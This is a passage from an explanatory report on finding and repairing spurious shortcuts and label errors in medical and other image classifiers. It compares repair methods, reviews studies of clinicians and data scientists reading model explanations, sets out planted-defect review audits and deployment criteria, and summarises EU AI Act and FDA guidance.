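| Camelyon17, two-sided | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
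| Average of the nine | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |
| Average worst group | 22.3 | 35.8 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 60.5 | 63.4 |

The three explanation-based methods (P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD) generally did better than the other two. CFKD was the most consistent, ranking first on six datasets and second on two more. On the one-sided Camelyon17 data, however, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% with CFKD. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging the generated tissue images takes expert knowledge.

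DFR was at a disadvantage here because it had to reuse training images, whereas the recommended procedure is to retrain the last layer on images the network has not seen. The network already classified nearly all the training images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the layer barely changed. On Follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still misclassified some of them, DFR came second.

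There are reasons for some caution about the ranking. Bender helped to develop CFKD, and its teacher in these tests was a model trained on unbiased data, which a developer dealing with a real defect would not have. Each dataset had only one starting model, and results varied. On the two-sided Camelyon17 data, DFR reached 63.2% in this study but 71.9% in Bender and colleagues' paper, apparently on the same task and from the same starting accuracy of 55.3%. Differences of a few points between methods may therefore mean little, but CFKD's average lead over DFR is larger, at about 15 points.

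CFKD also takes the most computation. P-ClArC typically finished in a minute or two, and Group DRO in at most two hours.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

All the methods except CFKD require someone to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the test with labels estimated by SpRAy, the method that groups similar heat maps. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Each pair of figures in the table gives the average group accuracy with true labels, then with estimated labels.

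| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD (no labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 | 83.9 |
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 | 79.6 |
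| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 | 75.4 |

Most repairs still helped on average, but the averages don't show that some harmed the worst group. On the one-sided Camelyon17 data, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true labels but lowered it to 38.6% with estimated ones. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also lowered worst-group accuracy.

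The estimated labels were least reliable for the groups that mattered most. On Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a minority group that had only ten, and 20% of the 30 belonged there. Its automatic clusters were almost never usable, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on a plot of the heat maps. They already knew which cue to look for, and a developer who didn't would probably do worse.

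The tiny validation set made it hard to choose between versions of a repair. With two images in a minority group, a model that guesses has a one in four chance of getting both right. If a developer tried 100 settings and every resulting model guessed, about 25 would look perfect on that group. On Follicles, P-ClArC scored 76.6% with the setting that looked best in validation, but another setting would have scored 81.1%. Extra minority cases may therefore help more in the validation set than in the training set.

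Asking an expert to label a few images may work better than SpRAy. Nadir and colleagues labelled ten images from each group by hand. They averaged the representations of the images with the cue, did the same for those without it, and assigned every other image to the nearer average. The resulting cue labels had an AUC of 0.97 for medical devices in chest X-rays and 0.81 for rulers in skin images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

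SpurCon, the repair the researchers built on these labels, trains the model to give similar representations to images that share a patient and diagnosis but differ in the cue. On the skin images, its worst-group accuracy was 65.0% and its average accuracy was 80.3%, both better than reweighting. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the estimated labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7%. The smallest test group had 27 images, so if it was the worst group, each image accounted for 3.7 points of worst-group accuracy.

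### Harm done by a repair

A repair for one group can harm another. On the two-sided Squares data, Group DRO raised accuracy on the minority images from almost zero to about half, but it introduced new errors on the majority groups. On the one-sided version, DFR with estimated labels overcorrected, and one of the majority groups became the least accurate group. The developer should therefore compare every group's accuracy before and after the repair, not just that of the group it was meant to help.

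Deleting suspect examples can remove rare but valid cases. Suppose 180 of 300 deleted scans had wrong labels, and the other 120 were correct scans of an uncommon disease with only 150 examples in the training data. Overall accuracy could rise even though the model lost four-fifths of its examples of that disease. Experts should review suspect examples before anyone deletes them, and the test set should include enough rare cases to detect a drop in accuracy on them.

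Removing one shortcut can also lead a model to use another. Delzer and Bender did not test this directly, because each dataset had a single designated cue, but they came across possible replacements. In the Camelyon17 data, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these showed healthy tissue. In Blond, SpRAy often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. A model that can no longer use the hospital's colours or a person's gender could use cues like these instead. In the pneumonia X-rays, cropping out the metal token would have left dozens of other regions that identified the hospital.

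Methods that balance groups become harder to use as the number of cues grows. With two classes and $k$ cues that are each present or absent, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups, so one cue gives 4 groups, three give 16 and five give 64. A dataset of 1,000 images would have no examples of some combinations. CFKD can in principle correct several shortcuts together, because its generator searches for different ways to change the same prediction. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD improved models even when the designated cue was uncorrelated with the label, and suggest that it had corrected other, unknown shortcuts. The models could also have improved because they learned from a better-trained teacher.

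The developer can check whether the repaired model has learned another shortcut by generating new counterfactual images for it. Before the repair, Bender and colleagues' generator changed the model's prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by altering the copyright tag, but afterwards it had to alter the mouth.

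## Human review and the decision to deploy

An explanation helps find a data defect only if the person reading it notices the defect. Developers can study explanations before release. After release, clinicians, loan officers and other users may see one beside each prediction. These are different tasks, and success or failure at one is weak evidence of how people will do at the other.

### Clinicians and a biased model

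In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, these clinicians read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the failure.

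Each clinician judged two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Six more cases came with a model's ratings of the three diagnoses. A reasonably accurate model rated three of these cases, and a deliberately biased one rated the other three. The clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the ratings with heat maps on the X-rays (226 clinicians) or the ratings alone (231 clinicians).

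The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which gave a careful reader a clue that something was wrong.

| Model | Heat maps | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
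|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have helped a little, but they left most of the harm in place. Jabbour attributes this to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

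The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the sound one raised it. If these averages held in practice, a model without heat maps would lower overall accuracy once its bias affected more than about a fifth of cases ($2.9/(2.9+11.3) \approx 0.20$).

The clinicians saw one patient at a time and had to make a diagnosis. A developer who reviews the model before release can compare hundreds of patients, and would not need a heat map to see the pneumonia ratings jump at age 80. The study is strong evidence against relying on users to catch defects that a developer has missed, but weak evidence about how well developers would find defects themselves.

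### Data scientists looking for faults

Data scientists also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they often met in their work. They then watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools to look for such problems, and surveyed another 197 to test the findings.

The researchers tested two tools. One was a version of the readable models that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia, which show a curve for each input. The other was SHAP, a feature attribution method that uses the Shapley rule to divide a prediction among the inputs. According to the summary in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), the data scientists trusted the tools too much, misused them and generally could not explain the plots. Lack of technical training is an unlikely cause, since they all came from one large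 technology company.

A smaller study had better results. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports interviews with ten machine learning practitioners who used a tool based on weight of evidence. For a class $h$ and a piece of evidence $e$, such as a patient's fever, this is

$$\text{woe}(h : e) = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Adding the weight of evidence to a class's log odds before the evidence gives its log odds afterwards. Most participants answered questions about the model successfully, but they struggled with the starting probabilities. This can matter because the same evidence leads to different final probabilities depending on the starting one. If a fever is ten times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, finding a fever raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 50% to 91%, but from 2% to only 17%.

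The practitioners had a tutorial, and the researchers concluded that even experienced people need a good one. The practitioners also had specific questions to answer, which is easier than finding a fault that nobody has mentioned. The study had only ten participants and used a different tool, so it cannot show which of these differences mattered.

### When explanations helped

Explanations often look useful in studies where the model is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped people judge possible throat infections more accurately, but it tested only correct advice. An explanation that merely persuades people to follow advice would also raise accuracy in such a study.

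Suppose a task has two possible answers, the advice is right in a share $a$ of cases, and explanations make people follow it $u$ percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy then changes by

$$a\,u - (1-a)\,u = (2a-1)\,u$$

With $u = 10$, accuracy rises by 10 points if the advice is always right, by 4 points if it is right 70% of the time, and not at all if it is right half the time. Accuracy falls in any group for which the advice is usually wrong. A study of explanations therefore has to include wrong predictions, and should report results for right and wrong predictions separately.

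A 2026 review of medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. Because the three conditions came in sequence, practice could also have contributed to the gains.

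Another study in the review randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. Counterfactual images led to better understanding and more trust and satisfaction than LIME or relevance propagation. But the participants were not medical experts, and more trust is helpful only if the model is reliable. In a third study, 97 clinicians rated one type of heat map highly for clarity and trust, but we can't tell from a survey of opinions whether they would have spotted a defect.

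There is less evidence on similar training examples. In the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, showing people influential examples lowered their ratings of both sound and defective dog-breed models. That is a reason to use training examples to choose which records to check, as in a search for wrong labels, and to be wary of judging a whole model by looking at them.

### Setting up a review before release

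A review team needs someone who can interpret the explanations, someone who knows the subject and someone who knows how the data was produced. For X-rays, the third person might be the technician who places the markers. At least one reviewer should come from outside the development team, since outsiders found all three documented defects that had reached working systems. Before starting, each reviewer should take a tutorial and correctly interpret a few practice explanations with known answers.

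The choice of cases determines which defects the reviewers can see:

| Cases | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| A random sample from each class | Wrong labels that agree with one another, and how common errors are |
| Records whose labels the model or an influence score finds suspicious | Isolated wrong labels |
| Confident errors | Wrong labels, and groups on which the model fails |
| Correct predictions | Shortcuts, which often give the right answer |
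| Pairs with and without a suspected cue | Reliance on that cue |
| Cases from every hospital, scanner and age group | Gaps in the data, and cues specific to a source |

Reviewers should judge a model's prediction separately from the reason given for it. In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, medical experts assessed a model's diagnoses for five people, some with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment. All five diagnoses were correct. In 14% of responses, the experts accepted the diagnosis but rejected the reason given for it, which a single question about agreement could have missed. In another 15%, they rejected the correct diagnosis, so experts' objections also need checking.

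It also helps if reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's, and again before they see the explanation. The coordinator can then tell whether the explanation changed anyone's mind, and in which direction.

Reviewers should be asked to check specific cues, such as whether left–right markers, scanner type or the presence of a chest drain affects the prediction, rather than whether the model "seems reasonable". But a list can lead reviewers to overlook cues that aren't on it, so one reviewer could work without it and propose others. The developer should then test every suspected cue by editing it or comparing matched cases.

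### Measuring the review with planted defects

When a review finds nothing, the data may be sound or the reviewers may have missed a defect. The developer can measure how often reviewers miss defects by planting some in a copy of the data. Reviewers should know that some records or models may contain planted defects, but not how many or which ones.

Suppose the developer plants 20 wrong labels and the reviewers find 14. Their sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%, but this applies only to errors of the kind that were planted. If the planted errors were random flips and the real ones are repeated mistakes on scarred lungs, the reviewers may find far fewer than 70% of the real ones. Errors copied from past disagreements between radiologists would make the test more realistic.

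The result also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If the same reviewers find 35 real errors, and real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones, the records they checked contained about 50, so about 15 remain. If real errors are harder to find and the reviewers catch only 35% of them, the records contained about 100, so about 65 remain.

Shortcuts are harder to test in this way because a reviewer who notices a planted tag once has found it everywhere. A tag planted on 2,000 images therefore tests the reviewer only once, while 20 wrong labels provide 20 separate tests. To test reviewers on shortcuts more than once, the developer would have to train several models with different planted cues and mix them with sound models. Including sound models also shows how often reviewers reject them.

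If a share $\pi$ of comparable models have a certain kind of shortcut, and reviewers reject a share $s$ of the models that have it and a share $f$ of those that do not, the chance that a model has the shortcut after passing review is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With $\pi = 0.3$, $s = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, this is 12.5%. A clean review more than halves the original 30% risk, but one in eight approved models still has the shortcut.

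Developers can also test whether reviewers use explanations by planting false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test with clinicians choosing insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the links between patient features and their contributions to the recommended dose, and experts checked that none of the results happened to be plausible. The researchers did not warn the clinicians that these explanations were false. Reviewers who reach the same conclusions with true and shuffled explanations are not using the explanations.

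The planted data and the models trained on them should stay in a separate copy, so that the test does not add defects to the released system.

### What should stop deployment

The hospital or agency should set its criteria before it sees the results. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a project may find reasons to accept whatever score it gets. The following rules fit the evidence on each kind of defect, although the right limits depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

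| Finding | Decision | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The label measures something other than what the decision requires | Stop | A better label |
| An input gives away the answer only after staff have acted | Stop | Retraining without it, and good results on predictions made before staff act |
| Editing an irrelevant cue changes many predictions | Stop | A repair that passes the same test and works at other sites |
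| A group that the model will serve has few or no test cases | Exclude the group, or stop if staff cannot identify its members | Enough new cases, with acceptable results |
| Experts dispute many of the test labels | Postpone the decision | A test set that several experts have checked |
| A heat map highlights an odd area, but editing the area has no effect | Continue, and record the finding | Later evidence that the area matters |

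A minimum for worst-group performance should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. If a model detects 18 of 20 sick patients in a group, the detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If it detects 90 of 100, the rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 83% to 94%. A hospital that requires at least 80% could accept the second result but not the first.

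Rejecting a flawed model also does harm if the decisions made without it are worse. A fair test compares how well staff decide with the model and without it. The model's accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy it, because the clinicians in Jabbour's study did worse with biased advice than with none.

### Validation, records and monitoring

External validation should include sites where the suspected cues differ. If the original hospital tags its sickest patients, for example, another site could be a hospital that tags nobody. The test should use the alert threshold planned for real use, count only predictions made early enough to help, and report results for each subgroup. Running the model at the hospital that plans to use it, with its output hidden from staff, can also reveal late or missing inputs.

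If users will see a model's explanations, those need external validation too. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* used data from one hospital to train a model that rates surgeons' skill, then compared the reliability of its explanations for surgeons operating on prostates of different sizes. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability for the two groups was 0.54 and 0.47 at the first hospital, 0.63 and 0.63 at the second, and 0.58 and 0.63 at the third. Because the gap between the groups differed at each hospital, a check at any one would have been misleading about the other two.

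The developer should record where the data came from, what each label means, who assigned it, and which groups are missing. The record should also include the review's measured sensitivity and every suspected defect, with the test that confirmed or rejected it, so that someone investigating a later failure can avoid repeating old tests. Storing the exact data version with each model lets the developer retrain without suspect examples, and storing checkpoints would allow a later search with TracIn.

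After release, staff should track missing inputs, the number of alerts, and error rates in each important group. Suppose a group has 50 cases a month and the model normally gets 10% of them wrong. An alarm set for ten or more errors a month would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would have a 56% chance of going off in any month and an 80% chance within two months. The same increase would take longer to detect in a smaller group.

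Outcomes recorded after release can mislead because staff act on the predictions. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient recovers, the record may make a correct warning look like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could learn that these patients were never at risk, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was safe. Staff should record who received an alert and what they did about it.

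### European rules on data and explanations

The EU's AI Act was published in 2024 and is in force, according to EUR-Lex. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, law enforcement and decisions on public benefits. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to safety laws, including many medical devices.

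Article 10 requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must look for biases that could endanger people or cause unlawful discrimination, take steps against them, and identify gaps in the data. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. That requirement would have made the developers of a care-management algorithm write down that they were using cost as a measure of need, which might have prompted someone to question the assumption.

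These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including those of Article 10, where product safety law already gives equal protection. The duties for medical devices may therefore change before they start.

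| Rule | Date of application, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 10, for Annex III systems such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 4a, on using sensitive data to detect bias | Already applies |
| Article 86, on explanations of decisions | 2 August 2026 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. It is unclear whether retraining on repaired data would count as a significant change. If it did, a provider could avoid the new duties by not fixing a known defect.

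In the Regulation, the date 2 August 2030 appears in the paragraph on older systems. Two law firms' summaries, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and one by Cooley, give it as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities, but a welfare agency that buys a new system in 2028 may not have until then to comply.

Article 4a makes it easier to test subgroups. Organisations often lack data on ethnicity or health because privacy law restricts its use. Providers of high-risk systems already had limited permission to process such data to detect and correct bias, and the 2026 law extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and may not give other parties access. The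 ban on access protects the people concerned but could make outside audits harder.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that deployers make using high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or rights. The deployer must then explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, the right applies even if a human took part in the decision, whereas the related rule in EU privacy law covers only fully automated decisions.

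The right in Article 86 covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. A rejected borrower may therefore have it, but a patient whose scan was analyzed by a diagnostic device usually will not. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. The 2026 law left Article 86's start date unchanged, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and exempts many older systems.

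Neither article requires training-example explanations or heat maps. A bank could correctly tell an applicant that it refused them mainly because of their low income, even if the model had learned the importance of income from biased data. The right may help someone challenge a decision, but it doesn't let them inspect the training data.

### US guidance on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Its most detailed advice on training data is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), a draft guidance that is not binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that finalising this guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

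The FDA draft deals directly with shortcuts. It gives the example of melanoma pictures that include a ruler, and warns that a spurious correlation is particularly hard to find if the test data share it. It recommends that manufacturers:

- use test data that the developers have not seen, generally from different sites than the development data, with at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be appropriate;
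- report results with confidence intervals and compare patient groups, sites and equipment;
- explain how they established the true diagnosis, how uncertain it is and how much clinicians disagree about it;
- have annotators work independently, and plan how to handle wrong annotations.

Manufacturers may remove incorrect or incomplete records from the development data, but should process test data only in ways that reflect real use. Otherwise, the test could leave out the blurred and incomplete cases on which the device is most likely to fail. The draft also suggests telling users about known gaps, such as a rare form of a disease that few patients in the training data had.

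These recommendations call for tests at new sites, so they would probably have exposed several of the documented X-ray shortcuts. The draft also leaves explanations partly up to the user, listing heat maps among the displays that users may be able to switch on or off. Jabbour's results suggest that a manufacturer should test such a display on users before counting it as protection against a biased model.

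For repairs after release, the FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025) covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A manufacturer that expects to add training data from patients in under-represented groups could include the retraining and the subgroup tests in its plan.

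Regulation of generative AI is at an earlier stage. In a discussion paper of 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use it, and how to evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor reports that draft guidance on the subject is another priority for the coming year.
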